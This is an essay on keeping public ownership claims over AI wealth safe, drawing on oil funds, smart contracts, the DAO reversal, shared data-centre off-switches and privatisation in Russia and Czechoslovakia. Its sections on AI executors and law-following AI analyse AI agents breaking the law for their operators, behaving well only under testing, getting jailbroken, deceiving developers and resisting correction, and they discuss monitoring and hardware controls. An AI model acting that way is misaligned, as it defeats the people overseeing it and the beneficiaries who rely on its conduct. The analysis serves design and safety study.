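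This is an example of Fearon's commitment problem. Chad may have meant its promises in 1999, when the Bank's help was the quickest way to get its oil to market. But Chad needed the Bank less once the pipeline was built, and by then the companies had spent billions of dollars on equipment they couldn't take with them if they fell out with the government.

The account in London gave the Bank some leverage for longer than its loans did. The freeze brought Chad back to negotiations and produced a promise that, on paper, covered more spending than the original law. But the account was useful only while the companies paid into it. Keeping the money abroad protected only what had already arrived, because the oil and the people pumping it were in Chad.

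The evaluators thought the government probably spent more on priority sectors than it would have without the Bank. They blamed the failure mainly on the government's lack of commitment, and doubted that any other design could have made up for it. The government blamed its security problems, and rebels did attack the capital in 2006 and 2008.

### What kept the other two funds going

In Chad, only foreigners could refuse Déby. Parliament passed his government's changes to the oil law the same year he removed the limit on presidential terms through a referendum that the opposition boycotted. Alaska and Norway, by contrast, had elections that governments could lose, and several institutions had to agree before anyone could take the funds' money.

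Political disagreement protects the funds' capital. Nothing leaves Norway's fund without a resolution of parliament, and Alaska's principal can't be spent without the support of two-thirds of each house of the legislature. Disagreement can also keep money from recipients. Alaska's governor alone halved the 2016 dividend, and restoring it would have taken three-quarters of the legislature. Under the Sanders bill, shares would likewise stay in the fund whenever Congress failed to agree on a payment.

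Courts have had a more limited role. Alaska's judges relied on the state constitution when they refused to guarantee the dividend, but the same constitution would let them stop the legislature from spending the principal. Norway's courts have done little to protect its fund, since parliament can legally do almost anything with it.

It is hard to say how much credit the funds' rules deserve. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and Alaska was part of one. They may have kept their funds because they already had good institutions, which would fit Chad's experience. If so, copying the rules elsewhere would achieve little.

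### Oil money and AI shares

The United States has courts, competing parties and voters who would notice a missing payment, so an American AI fund would start with more protection than Chad's. But Social Security is a discouraging precedent. The original 1935 act was supposed to build up a large reserve from payroll taxes, according to the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning think tank at Stanford. Within four years, Congress had largely abandoned the plan and was moving to pay pensions out of current taxes.

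Oil is also a different kind of asset from an AI company. It stays in the ground until somebody extracts it, and a company that dislikes the tax can't move the field. The value of AI companies depends on continued innovation, as the Hoover Institution points out, so a levy that discouraged innovation could shrink the wealth the public was meant to share. This objection is stronger against taking half of a company than against taking 5%.

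Norway also sells its oil, a single risky product, and buys small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, so the fund would survive a collapse in the oil price. An AI fund could copy this by gradually selling its AI shares and buying a broad range of investments. But it would then lose its votes in the developers and miss most of the gains if a few of them took over much of the economy, which is the outcome early distribution is supposed to insure against.

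Investing abroad makes it harder for Norwegian ministers to use the fund to reward friends or punish enemies at home. An American fund that held shares in American AI developers would make this easier, because the government would have a large stake in companies it also regulates. A smaller country that bought American AI shares would avoid this problem, but would depend on the American government to respect its ownership. Norway depended on Russia in the same way, and could not sell its Russian shares after the invasion of Ukraine.

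Canada divides control in another way. The federal government can't change the law governing the national pension fund, which manages more than C$700 billion, without broad agreement from the provinces. An American AI fund could similarly require the consent of many states before Congress changed its rules. An ordinary act of Congress could repeal that requirement, so securing it would take a constitutional amendment. The amendment could also guarantee the payments themselves, which Alaska's amendment does not do.

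The public's attachment to the money may be the hardest thing to copy. Alaska's first dividend, in 1982, was worth more than $3,000 in today's prices and gave nearly every household a reason to defend the programme from the start. A 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each American about $6 a year at the company's April 2026 valuation. Few people would notice if the government stopped paying it, so an AI fund might have very few defenders in its first years, when it would be easiest to abolish.

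## Payouts that run by code, shared off-switches and AI executors

In 2016 Alaska's governor halved the state's dividend by refusing to release the money. A *self-executing payout* would give nobody that power, because code or some other standing mechanism triggers the payment without a new decision by the payer. People use the label for very different things. A smart contract is a program that moves money between accounts on a shared digital ledger. A shared off-switch lets several parties stop a company's machines if its owners or its government break a deal. An AI executor is an AI system instructed to honour people's claims, even if its operator doesn't want it to.

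Payouts that run by code, shared off-switches and AI executors all have to end in some physical event, such as a family getting food or a data centre shutting down. For each, we can ask what has to happen in the physical world and who can prevent it.

### A payout by smart contract

Ethereum, the best-known platform for smart contracts, is a ledger with identical copies on thousands of computers. The computers run the same programs and compare results, so nobody can change a balance by editing one copy.

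Suppose an AI developer wants to pay $100 to each of 100 million people in any year when its profit exceeds $100 billion. With a smart contract, the payout would go like this:

1. The developer deposits $10 billion worth of digital tokens in the contract, and somebody enters the recipients' account addresses.
2. At the end of the year, somebody reports the developer's profit to the contract.
3. If the reported figure is above $100 billion, the contract sends $100 in tokens to each address.
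4. The recipients exchange their tokens for dollars or goods.

The code only sends the payments. The ledger holds addresses but doesn't identify the people behind them, so a registrar has to decide who goes on the payout list, stop anyone from signing up twice and help people who lose their passwords. If the registrar left out a whole region, nobody there would be paid, even if the program ran without errors.

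The contract also can't spend money it doesn't hold. It can't withdraw from the developer's bank account, so it pays out only if the developer deposits money. A contract that already holds the tokens is therefore an early transfer, while one that waits for deposits from future profits is a pledge written in code. This distinction matters a great deal for AI because profits that might be earned in 2040 can't be deposited today.

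A developer could put shares in the contract instead. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has let companies keep their share registers on this kind of ledger since 2017. But the board would still have to declare a dividend, and a court would still decide who owned the shares if the company disputed the ledger.

The profit report is another weak point. A program on a ledger cannot read a company's accounts, so it relies on an outside source, which programmers call an oracle. If the developer made $101 billion but the oracle reports $99 billion, the program follows its rule and pays nobody. The contract could use the middle figure from several oracles so that one false report couldn't change the result, but the oracles would probably all get their figures from the developer's own accounts.

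Once the tokens are in the contract and the report has arrived, the developer cannot stop the payment by changing its mind, unless it has kept an administrator's key. Many contracts have one so that programmers can correct mistakes. A contract without this key protects recipients better than a pledge does.

The recipients then need somebody to accept their tokens. A token that tracks the dollar is valuable because a company promises to redeem it, and that company can usually freeze it. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from, and the token issuer Circle froze more than $75,000 of its dollar tokens at the listed addresses. The ledger still showed the balances, but nobody could move them. Tokens without an issuer, such as ether, Ethereum's own currency, can't be frozen this way, but shopkeepers can still refuse them, and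 a government can punish shopkeepers who accept them.

### How Ethereum's users reversed the DAO

The ledger is harder to interfere with than the people around it, but a large enough group of users can change it. They did so in 2016 after an attack on the DAO, an investment fund that existed as a program on Ethereum. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Confirms Certain ICOs Are Securities Offerings; Regulators Renew Focus on Cryptocurrencies*, the fund sold about 1.15 billion tokens in a month for roughly 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million. Token holders were going to share any returns and vote on which projects to finance. Under the fund's terms, the code prevailed over any description of it.

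An investor could leave the fund by calling a function named "split", which moved their ether into a new fund. The flaw was that the code sent the ether before reducing the investor's recorded balance. On 17 June somebody exploited this by calling the function repeatedly from inside itself, as Ethereum's co-founder explained that day (Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*). An investor with 100 ether who repeated the call 30 times could collect 3,000. The attacker took about a third of the fund's money, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs.

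The program did something its code allowed but its investors had not expected. Nobody had forged an entry or stolen a password. The program's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about four weeks, which gave others time to respond. Fortune (2016) reported that a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried to take the money back by similar methods and partly succeeded.

Ethereum's developers then wrote a new version of the software with a single exception to the ledger's rules. The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the platform, did not claim the authority to impose it. Just before the change, Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the foundation nor any other single entity could make the decision, and that no decision was the right one. Each operator of an Ethereum computer had to choose which version to run.

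On 20 July the new version moved about 12 million ether, without the usual signatures from the accounts that held it, into a contract from which the DAO's investors could reclaim their money. About 85% of miners, who added new entries to the ledger, switched to the new version, according to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016). Six days later the foundation put its resources behind the changed ledger. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) cited how widely other software had adopted it and the result of an online poll weighted by how much ether each voter held.

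A minority kept running the old software. Their ledger became Ethereum Classic, whose "Declaration of Independence" defends the original record as "absolute truth". Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned it on both ledgers, and the attacker still had the stolen ether on the old one. Exchanges, programmers and buyers, rather than the code, settled which ledger was the real Ethereum by mostly using the new one. The old ledger's currency has since traded at a small fraction of the new one's price.

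The reversal took more than a month of persuasion, and even Ethereum's founders could not force the minority to join. A developer that regretted a payout would have little chance of reversing it alone. But operators who can return stolen money can also take money from its rightful owners. This would be easier if a few companies ran most of the computers, or if one government could give orders to all the operators.

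Governments can also act against the people and companies around a contract rather than the program itself. A court can issue orders to the registrar, the oracle and the company that redeems the tokens. In July 2017 the SEC, the American securities regulator, concluded that federal securities law may cover sales by "virtual" organisations, whatever technology they use (SEC 2017). WilmerHale quotes the SEC's view that the law applies to a decentralised organisation just as it does to a traditional company.

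### Keys to a data centre

A shared off-switch would act on machines directly. Bostrom includes one in his proposal for open global investment, to reassure foreign shareholders that the United States won't seize the AI company they have invested in. In his sketch, each of M countries holds a cryptographic key, which lets it sign messages that nobody else can forge. Every country regularly sends a signed message to the American data centres, which keep running only while messages from at least N countries arrive.

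For example, nine countries might hold keys, and the data centres might need messages from four of them to run. The machines would keep running if five countries withheld their messages, but would stop if six did, because only three messages would arrive. No single country could therefore halt the company, but any two-thirds of them could, until they were satisfied that the United States was respecting their rights.

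The switch is harder to defeat because the machines stop when they no longer receive messages. If they stopped only on receiving a shutdown command, the American government could cut the cable before the command arrived. Under Bostrom's scheme, cutting the cable would stop the machines. He also mentions the reverse design, in which enough countries could sign an instruction that disables the hardware. That instruction would be easier to block, but a broken cable wouldn't cause a shutdown.

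The choice of N is a trade-off between blackmail and bribery. It takes N of the M countries to keep the machines running and M − N + 1 to stop them, so raising one number lowers the other. With nine keys, if the data centres need eight messages to keep running, any two countries can stop them, and a hostile pair could demand money or weapons in return for leaving them on. If the data centres need only two, the United States can ignore seven of the countries as long as the other two are loyal allies.

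Stealing another country's keys would help the United States in the same way, because it could then send messages in that country's name, but it would not help a blackmailer, who has to stop messages from arriving.

A low threshold also protects against accidental shutdowns. Suppose each country has a 1% chance of failing to send its message on time, and the failures are unrelated. If all nine messages are necessary, the machines have a nearly 9% chance of stopping. If four are enough, at least six countries have to fail at once, and the chance falls below one in ten billion. But real failures are often related. All nine countries might use the same faulty software, or a war might cut several of them off together. A shutdown could stop hospitals, banks and power grids that rely on the company's AI, including those in the countries that hold the keys.

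### Removing the switch

The machines must be built so that they cannot run without the messages. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, discuss secure mechanisms inside AI chips that could block unauthorised computations, much as an iPhone's hardware lets Apple control which apps its owner can install. (Cullen O'Keefe also led the work on the Windfall Clause.) They argue that AI hardware is easier to regulate than other parts of AI development because it is easy to detect and count, and only a few suppliers make it.

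The host government has an advantage over the key holders because the data centres are on its soil. Its engineers could replace the chips or copy the AI models onto computers that have no shared off-switch. Foreign inspectors might notice, but its police could remove them.

The switch would therefore only delay the government, and whether it deters a seizure depends on how much output is lost during the delay. For instance, foreigners might own $500 billion of the company's shares, and its data centres might produce $1 billion of value a day. If the government needs 90 days to get around the switch, seizing those shares gains it $500 billion and costs it $90 billion in lost output. The switch would deter the government only if getting around it took more than 500 days, or if the foreign governments could impose other penalties too.

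The government could also prepare by building data centres without off-switches. If total capacity doubles every year and nothing new has a switch, the share that foreigners can turn off falls from 100% to 12.5% in three years. Bostrom expects a host government to want full access to the most capable AI once it becomes critical to national security. Such a government is very unlikely to let foreign governments turn off its military computers, which are the machines that someone seeking sole control would most want to keep running.

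Bostrom suggests that if the United States broke its side of the bargain, other governments could seize the company's assets on their own soil as a last resort. To stop them from seizing a data centre, the United States would have to send troops or destroy the building, whereas removing an off-switch in Virginia would take only technicians. But a country that seized a data centre might keep its output and give nothing to small shareholders, including its own citizens.

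### A strike by the owners of machines

Trammell and Ho describe a version in which each citizen would own some of the equipment and could switch it off. They compare this to workers withholding their labour in a strike. The comparison works for the basic bargain. A factory owner gives striking workers a raise because an idle factory loses money, and a company might keep paying dividends for the same reason.

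Robot owners would have less leverage than strikers, though, because a company can take a robot from its owner and remove the switch, while an employer cannot use a worker's skill without the worker. An automated factory might also build new robots within days, whereas training replacement workers takes time.

Organising would be difficult too. If 100 million people each own one delivery robot, a single owner who switches theirs off removes only a hundred-millionth of the fleet, so the owners would need something like a union. They would also need savings, because people who depend on dividends lose their income when they shut down the machines that earn it.

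Trammell and Ho compare the public benefit of widely spread capital to that of widespread gun ownership, which the American founders argued protects even people without guns from an oppressive state. But like a gun, a switch that protects its owner from a dictator could also help a terrorist, an extortionist or an angry teenager, and criminals would have millions of switches to try to steal. Trammell and Ho acknowledge "immense risks" in attaching destruction mechanisms to critical infrastructure if the design is wrong.

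Switches that only pause equipment are much safer than ones that destroy it, because people can reverse a mistake. They are also a weaker threat, since the operator gets the equipment back intact. A threat to destroy equipment might be stronger, but only against someone who believed the owners would ruin their own source of income. The case for switches seems better if a dozen governments hold secure keys than if every citizen holds one, although the governments would then decide what to demand on their citizens' behalf.

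### An AI system as executor

An executor carries out a will even if the heirs would prefer a different one. An AI system could do a similar job for ownership claims. It might keep a register of shares, calculate everyone's payment and refuse an order to delete a million names from it. Unlike a smart contract, it could read the company's accounts, notice signs of fraud and work out how a vague rule applies to a case its drafters didn't foresee. If it also ran the warehouses and delivery robots, it could deliver goods to people's homes.

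In *AGI and Lock-in*, which the research organisation Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Human institutions change partly because their founders die and their successors want different things. Digital institutions could avoid this by storing their rules in many copies and repairing any copy that differed from the majority. For example, if each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error at a particular point, and the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong there about three times in a million.

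The rules would still need interpretation, so the institution could also preserve AI systems that understand what the people who wrote them meant, and consult the same systems centuries later. If a working system's judgement started to drift, other copies could detect the change and restart it from the stored original.

This leaves the danger that somebody overthrows the institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and give it the means to defend itself. That condition is very demanding for an executor of ownership claims. A system that only ran a payments office would be easy to shut down. To prevent every company and government from doing so, it would need more force than all of them, which would give it a decisive advantage of its own. Existing powers might agree to create such a system while none of them was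 sure of winning, but they would be taking an enormous risk with the wording of its instructions.

Permanent rules would also make any mistakes in them permanent. If the executor had to divide the dividends among everyone alive in 2030, a child born in 2031 would never get anything. The rules could allow amendments, but whoever controlled the amendments could then cancel the payments. The same methods could preserve a dictator's rules just as well, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument about feasibility does not depend on the goals being good.

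### AI that follows the law

*Law-Following AI* proposes a less drastic kind of executor that obeys rules people can still change. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents, systems able to do expert work on a computer, should serve the people they work for only within the law. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so helps their boss and they expect to get away with it. Under the proposal, the law would give AI agents duties without giving them rights.

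The proposal matters most in government. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI henchmen would replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse a would-be dictator's orders. A henchman that handled dividend payments would stop a citizen's dividend if the leader told it to, while a law-following AI would ask for legal authority.

Replacing an official with an AI system can also leave a victim with nobody to sue. In an example from the article, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. But an AI warden isn't a "person" under that law, the medical staff acted on a forged note, and the state itself may be immune. A citizen cheated by an AI paymaster could also have nobody to sue.

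O'Keefe and colleagues want to test AI agents before they take up sensitive government posts and to exclude those that fail. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) specify that an agent should obey the law even when instructed to break it. To back this up, courts could annul the orders of an AI henchman, government systems could reject agents that lack proof of good conduct, and chips could block those agents from running. For example, a law-following system at a bank could reject an unverified agent's request to empty a public fund.

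However, a law-following executor protects a payment only as well as the law does. Alaska's dividend formula and the governor's veto seemed to conflict in 2016, and the state's highest court did not rule until 2017. An AI system in charge of the dividend would have had to guess how the court would rule, and if it had guessed correctly, it would have paid the smaller amount. A system that followed American law would also stop sending out an AI fund's dividends if Congress lawfully abolished them.

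The laws that AI agents are designed to follow might not include those that protect dividends. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws the agents should follow, and give priority to central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. These would probably cover theft and uncompensated seizure by the government, but might not cover a board's failure to pay a promised dividend, because that is usually a matter of company or contract law.

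### Whether the training holds

An AI executor is useful only if it behaves as intended even when somebody powerful wants it to do otherwise. O'Keefe and colleagues say current alignment methods, the techniques for making AI follow human intentions or rules, give no strong guarantee of this. Success at the most basic kind of alignment, making a system reliably do whatever its operator wants, could even make matters worse, because the system would then help an operator who wants to break the law.

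Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that imposing duties on something that isn't a legal person has precedent, because Spanish law already recognises certain entities without legal personality. It is more doubtful, for technical reasons, that AI systems would reliably comply, since a system might obey the law during tests and stop once oversight weakens.

O'Keefe and colleagues noted that alignment methods often failed in the leading models of 2025. A 2023 news report they cite described getting chatbots to ignore their safeguards as a new pastime. An operator who wanted to stop paying could try this on an AI executor, with far more time and access than an ordinary user has.

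Alignment researchers also worry that AI systems pursuing a goal might deceive their developers, gather resources and resist correction. An AI executor has to resist some interference to be of any use, so its designers would have to teach it to tell a powerful person's unlawful order from a legitimate repair. The hardest case would be an order from a government that no court could restrain, which trainers could simulate but not observe beforehand.

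Having several copies of a model check one another would catch a damaged file more reliably than a bad judgement. A majority vote works well only if the errors are independent, and copies of one model share the same training, so an argument that misleads one would probably mislead the rest. A different model could monitor them, and O'Keefe and colleagues describe using trusted AI systems to watch untrusted ones as a promising safety method. But someone would first have to establish that the monitor could be trusted.

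### Who can rewrite the instructions

Even a perfectly reliable executor would be useless if one person could change its instructions. The developer that trains the executor is an obvious threat, since it may also owe the money. Scott Alexander has argued that secretly rewriting an AI's instructions is hard, but a government that commanded the developer might not need secrecy.

Several parties could share control over changes to the model, as they do over Bostrom's data centres. For example, the developer, a court and representatives of the beneficiaries could each hold a key, and the hardware could reject any new version of the model that lacks at least two signatures. The developer could still change the model with the help of a compliant court. It could also leave the approved model untouched and connect the bank accounts and robots to a different one.

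Whoever interprets the law can also change what a law-following system does. An American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI agent in government could refuse to follow one. They also worry that a single trial judge might change the behaviour of every law-following AI at once, so they suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first.

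A system that predicted how a court would rule would need limits on what it could consider. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let it reason that an action was legal because the person it works for could bribe the judge or get a presidential pardon. This method would also not work well for the many rules that bind a government but rarely reach a court.

### How outsiders could check

Beneficiaries need more than the operator's word that the executor is still honouring their claims. Independent inspectors could test a copy of the model and publish its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Secure chips could then confirm that the model in use has the same fingerprint. This would reveal a substitution, as long as the inspectors trusted the chips and could see which system controlled the money.

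A matching fingerprint proves that the model is the one the inspectors tested, but not that their tests revealed how it would behave under pressure. O'Keefe and colleagues expect lawbreaking by AI agents to become harder to detect as the agents get better at deception. They suggest that the law could at least require developers to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and the results of any tests of how reliably the agents follow them.

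So inspectors have to watch what an executor does in realistic situations, not just ask whether it would refuse an unlawful order. For example, they could send it an unannounced, forged order to drop a region from the register and see whether it asks for legal authority. The order has to be convincing, because an executor that recognised it as a test might behave well only for the inspectors.

The inspectors would also need somebody to act on what they found. If they discovered that the operator had replaced the executor, they could go to court or ask the countries with keys to stop sending messages to the data centres. If the operator could ignore both, the beneficiaries would learn why their payments had stopped but could not restart them.

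## How holdings lose value without being seized

A shareholder can end up with almost nothing even if no government seizes the shares and every court does its job. People may sell their shares too cheaply. Managers may move a company's best assets into another company they own. New share issues may shrink existing shareholders' percentage of the company. New industries may also grow so large that the old holdings hardly matter. The first three happened quickly to citizens of Russia and Czechoslovakia in the 1990s, after their governments offered them a stake in much of each country's industry.

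### Russia's vouchers

According to Supyan, some Russian reformers argued that citizens were entitled to part of the state's wealth because they had helped to create it over several decades. In August 1992 President Boris Yeltsin decreed that every citizen could have a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Each voucher cost 25 roubles and had a face value of 10,000 roubles (Gateway to Russia, *How privatization changed the Soviet economy 30 years ago*), or about $25 (The Irish Times, *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*).

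The Russian state offered 148 million privatization vouchers from October 1992, The Moscow Times reported in *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*. Lieberman and Nellis (1995) put the number of participants at 144 million in the World Bank volume *Russia*. By the end of June 1994, between 12,000 and 14,000 medium-sized and large companies, employing about half of Russia's industrial workers, had become private. Two-thirds of industry was private by then, according to *Privatizing Russia* by Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who all took part in the reform.

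But only about 40 million Russians owned shares in a company or an investment fund at that point, just over a quarter of those who had taken part. Some families may have put several vouchers in one person's name. Many other people sold their vouchers.

Russians often had good reason to sell their vouchers. A voucher paid no income and was due to expire in mid-1994, and a pensioner could hardly tell which of several thousand companies would survive. Supyan points out that the vouchers were formally equal but that most citizens had no effective way to use them. The vouchers didn't carry the holder's name, so anyone with cash could collect them. The businessman Kakha Bendukidze used a large number of them to buy a controlling stake in the engineering company Uralmash. According to *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005), he paid a fraction of what the stake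 was worth a decade later.

People who kept their vouchers also got less than an equal share. Workers and managers could buy shares in their own company, often a majority, before outsiders could bid for the rest. Investment funds that collected vouchers from the public had to compete in the open auctions, where prices were much higher. *Voucher Privatization Funds* reports that these funds held 23.2% of all vouchers but got only 5.7% of the privatised companies.

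Ownership was highly concentrated within a decade. Guriev and Rachinsky traced the owners of about 1,700 large Russian firms in the summer of 2003 and found that 22 business groups controlled 39% of the firms' sales. Ten families or groups owned 60.2% of Russia's stock market, a larger proportion than in any other country with comparable data. Peter Boone and Denis Rodionov had earlier found that eight groups controlled 85% of the 64 largest privatised companies, according to The Moscow Times' *Big Eight Out Earn the Government*. Resale was only one cause of the concentration. The groups also bought companies from one another and squeezed out small shareholders.

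The people who sold early missed a long boom, though holding on would not have made them rich. According to figures in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010), $25 spread across the Russian stock market in November 1995 would have grown to about $870 by May 2008, provided nobody had cheated the investor.

Resale also deprived the reform of many of its defenders. Its designers had hoped that owning shares would give millions of people a reason to protect private property. Ten years after the vouchers expired, The Irish Times found that few Russians had any idea what had happened to their shares. In a July 2003 poll that Guriev and Rachinsky cite, 77% of respondents wanted a full or partial review of privatisation.

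An equal division of AI shares could become unequal if people were free to sell. An equal share of Anthropic is worth about $183, and people short of food or medicine would have good reason to sell theirs for cash.

### The later loans-for-shares sales

People often blame Russia's concentrated wealth on a different programme, loans for shares, which didn't involve citizens' vouchers. In 1995 the government borrowed about $800 million from a few businessmen and company managers. As security it gave them shares in 12 large companies, including several oil producers. The government didn't repay the loans, so the lenders auctioned the shares, usually to themselves.

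Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but argues that their importance has been exaggerated. The shares made up about 8–10% of the Russian stock market's value. The largest discounts went to Soviet-era managers who bought stakes in oil companies they already ran, and only eight of the 87 Russians on *Forbes* magazine's 2008 list of billionaires were connected with the programme. Guriev and Rachinsky also found that most of the owners on their list had not become rich through the programme. Russian ownership would therefore probably have become concentrated even without the auctions.

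The gas company Gazprom exchanged 58.9% of its shares for vouchers. Those shares were worth about $2.5 billion in October 1995, more than the stakes the state pledged in all 12 companies combined. Gazprom acquired 10% of its own shares this way and later sold them very cheaply to firms that belonged largely to relatives and associates of its executives.

### Tunnelling in Czech companies

Czech vouchers carried the holder's name, which made them harder to sell to a stranger. The Czechoslovak programme also gave workers and managers no special terms. Lieberman and Nellis count 1,491 companies it privatised in 1992 and 1993. But many citizens handed their vouchers to investment funds, and critics later accused the funds of *tunnelling*, the transfer of a company's assets to firms that its managers own.

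Fund managers could have a strong incentive to divert value from the companies their funds own. Suppose a fund owns 20% of a factory, and its manager gets a yearly fee of 2% of the fund's value. If the manager spends a year raising the factory's value by $10 million, the fund gains $2 million and the yearly fee rises by $40,000. If the manager instead persuades the factory to sell $10 million of machinery for $4 million to a company the manager secretly owns, that company gains $6 million at once. The fund loses $1.2 million, which reduces the manager's fee by only $24,000 a year.

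The factory's other shareholders still own as many shares as before. To get their money back, they would have to discover the sale, prove that the price was too low and pay a lawyer, and few people would do that for a stake worth a few hundred dollars.

Researchers disagree about how common this was. Cull, Matesova and Shirley, in *Ownership structure and the temptation to loot*, found evidence of both asset stripping by insiders and looting at privatised Czech companies. In looting, a company borrows heavily with no intention of repaying, and its insiders keep the money. Šuterová (2020) tested whether the funds earned less than their level of risk would predict, and concluded that tunnelling was less extensive than people believe. But such a test compares funds with the rest of the market. If insiders were taking money from most Czech companies, the whole market would have done badly and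 the funds might have looked normal.

### Moving a model out of an AI company

An AI developer could do something similar with its best model or its computing capacity. Suppose a public fund owns 10% of a developer worth $500 billion, of which $400 billion comes from the developer's best model and its contracts for computing power. The founders set up a new company, which buys the model and the contracts for $50 billion. The old company is left with $100 billion of other business and $50 billion in cash. The fund still owns 10%, but its shares have fallen in value from $50 billion to $15 billion.

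A sale this blatant would probably end up in court. A developer could be more subtle by keeping its current model and letting the new company train the next one. The old model would lose much of its value as soon as a better one came out. Only researchers, knowledge and access to chips would have moved to the new company. Since the developer would have sold no assets, a rule against selling them too cheaply might not apply.

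A fund could protect itself better if its claim covered any company the founders control or that uses the developer's models, staff or chips. It would also need the right to inspect contracts between those companies, and a rule that independent directors must approve those contracts. A complete ban on new companies would be too strict, because a developer may have honest reasons to create one, such as sharing the cost of a data centre with a partner.

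Protecting shareholders from tunnelling can conflict with protecting them from government seizure. Bostrom suggested overseas subsidiaries as a defence against seizure, but they would also make it harder for small shareholders to see where the company's value had gone.

### How new shares reduce old holdings

Dilution can happen openly, and it isn't always harmful. Suppose a developer has 100 shares worth $1 billion each, and a public fund owns ten of them. If the developer sells 100 new shares to outside investors for $1 billion each, it raises $100 billion and is then worth $200 billion. The fund's stake falls from 10% to 5%, which reduces its influence, but the stake is still worth $10 billion.

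If the company instead sells the 100 new shares to its founders for $100 million each, it raises only $10 billion. The company is then worth $110 billion and the fund's 5% is worth $5.5 billion, so $4.5 billion of the fund's wealth has gone to the founders.

Contracts can include several kinds of anti-dilution term, and they don't all work against both kinds of sale:

| Fund's protection | After the sale at $1 billion a share | After the sale at $100 million a share |
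|---|---|---|
| None | 5%, worth $10 billion | 5%, worth $5.5 billion |
| Right to buy a tenth of the new shares | 10%, worth $20 billion, if the fund pays $10 billion | 10%, worth $11 billion, if the fund pays $1 billion |
| Price adjustment | 5%, worth $10 billion | 8.7%, worth $9.6 billion |
| Guaranteed 10% | 10%, worth $20 billion, at no cost | 10%, worth $11 billion, at no cost |

A right to buy new shares, known as a pre-emptive right, protects a holder who has the cash to use it, which a schoolteacher or an underfunded public body may not. A holder without cash can still protect their wealth if they can sell the right to somebody else. In the cheap sale, the right to pay $100 million for a share worth $550 million is itself worth $450 million. Ten such rights are worth $4.5 billion, so selling them would make up for the fund's loss, although its percentage would still fall to 5%.

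Investors in start-ups often negotiate a price adjustment, which gives them extra shares if the company later sells new ones below a reference price. The table uses a common version, in which the adjustment depends on the number and price of the new shares. With a reference price of $1 billion, the fund's ten shares become about 18. The adjustment doesn't apply to sales at or above the reference price, so it protects the fund's wealth better than its influence. A fund that was given its shares has no purchase price to use as the reference price, so its contract would have to specify one.

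Only the guaranteed percentage protects both the holder's income and votes without requiring the holder to put in cash. The Sanders bill's levy on later share issues works this way, at the other shareholders' expense.

Even a guaranteed 10% of the shares can be worth much less than 10% of the business. The company could put its data centres into a subsidiary and sell most of the subsidiary to outsiders. It could also create a new class of shares that receives dividends first. To prevent this, the guarantee would have to extend to subsidiaries, and the fund would need a veto over new classes of shares.

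Treisman describes how some of Russia's new owners increased their control of companies partly by issuing extra shares to dilute minority shareholders, and broke or at least bent the law when it suited them. The investor Kenneth Dart owned about 12% of three subsidiaries of the oil company Yukos. Yukos used tricks to reduce his stake, and complained that he was blocking its plans in order to extract a high price, but they eventually settled. A citizen with a few shares had much less chance of getting a settlement. Yukos's market value rose more than fiftyfold between the end of 1996 and the end of 2003, so any percentage a shareholder lost in the early years would later have been worth far more.

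### What happened to the landed aristocracy

A shareholder who never sells, and whose company treats all shareholders fairly, can still own a shrinking part of the economy. Some people expect humans to live comfortably off their capital once AI does most of the work, but sceptics compare this to the position of Europe's landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocracy owned most of the land, then the main form of capital, and dominated politics, yet it lost most of its relative power over the next one or two centuries.

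The aristocrats' land stayed useful, but factories, mines and railways grew much faster, and most of the profits went to the people who built them. A landlord who had watched a field for decades knew roughly what it could yield and could take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus as rent. But the landlord couldn't tell how much a cotton mill on that field would earn, so an industrialist who knew more could pay an ordinary rent and keep the rest of the profit. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they had little need to sell a stake.

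Owning a little of everything through an index fund is only a partial remedy. Such a fund normally buys companies that are already large and listed on a stock exchange, whereas much of the growth in a period of rapid change happens in new, private companies. Funds that tracked the S&P 500, for example, shared in Anthropic's early growth only indirectly, through Amazon and Alphabet. A new business that can pay for its own growth may never sell shares to outsiders, in which case no fund can buy them.

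Ownership also gives investors little control over managers who know far more about the business. This gap in knowledge would widen if AI systems ran companies too quickly for people to follow, though owners with trustworthy AI systems of their own might keep up. Some of the new wealth might not belong to any human if the law let AI systems own property, which it currently doesn't.

The history is less clear than this comparison suggests. Many descendants of the British nobility are still rich. In France, Russia and China, revolutions destroyed aristocratic wealth, so those cases are weak evidence of what economic growth alone would have done. Britain is a better example of peaceful displacement, and the old families there lost far more of their dominance than of their money.

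### How quickly a share leaks away

Suppose the original owners begin with all the capital and lose 1% of their share to newcomers in every round of investment. After *n* rounds they have 0.99*ⁿ* of the total, which falls to half after about 69 rounds. That would take about 69 years at one round a year, but less than six years if AI sped up the economy so much that a round took a month.

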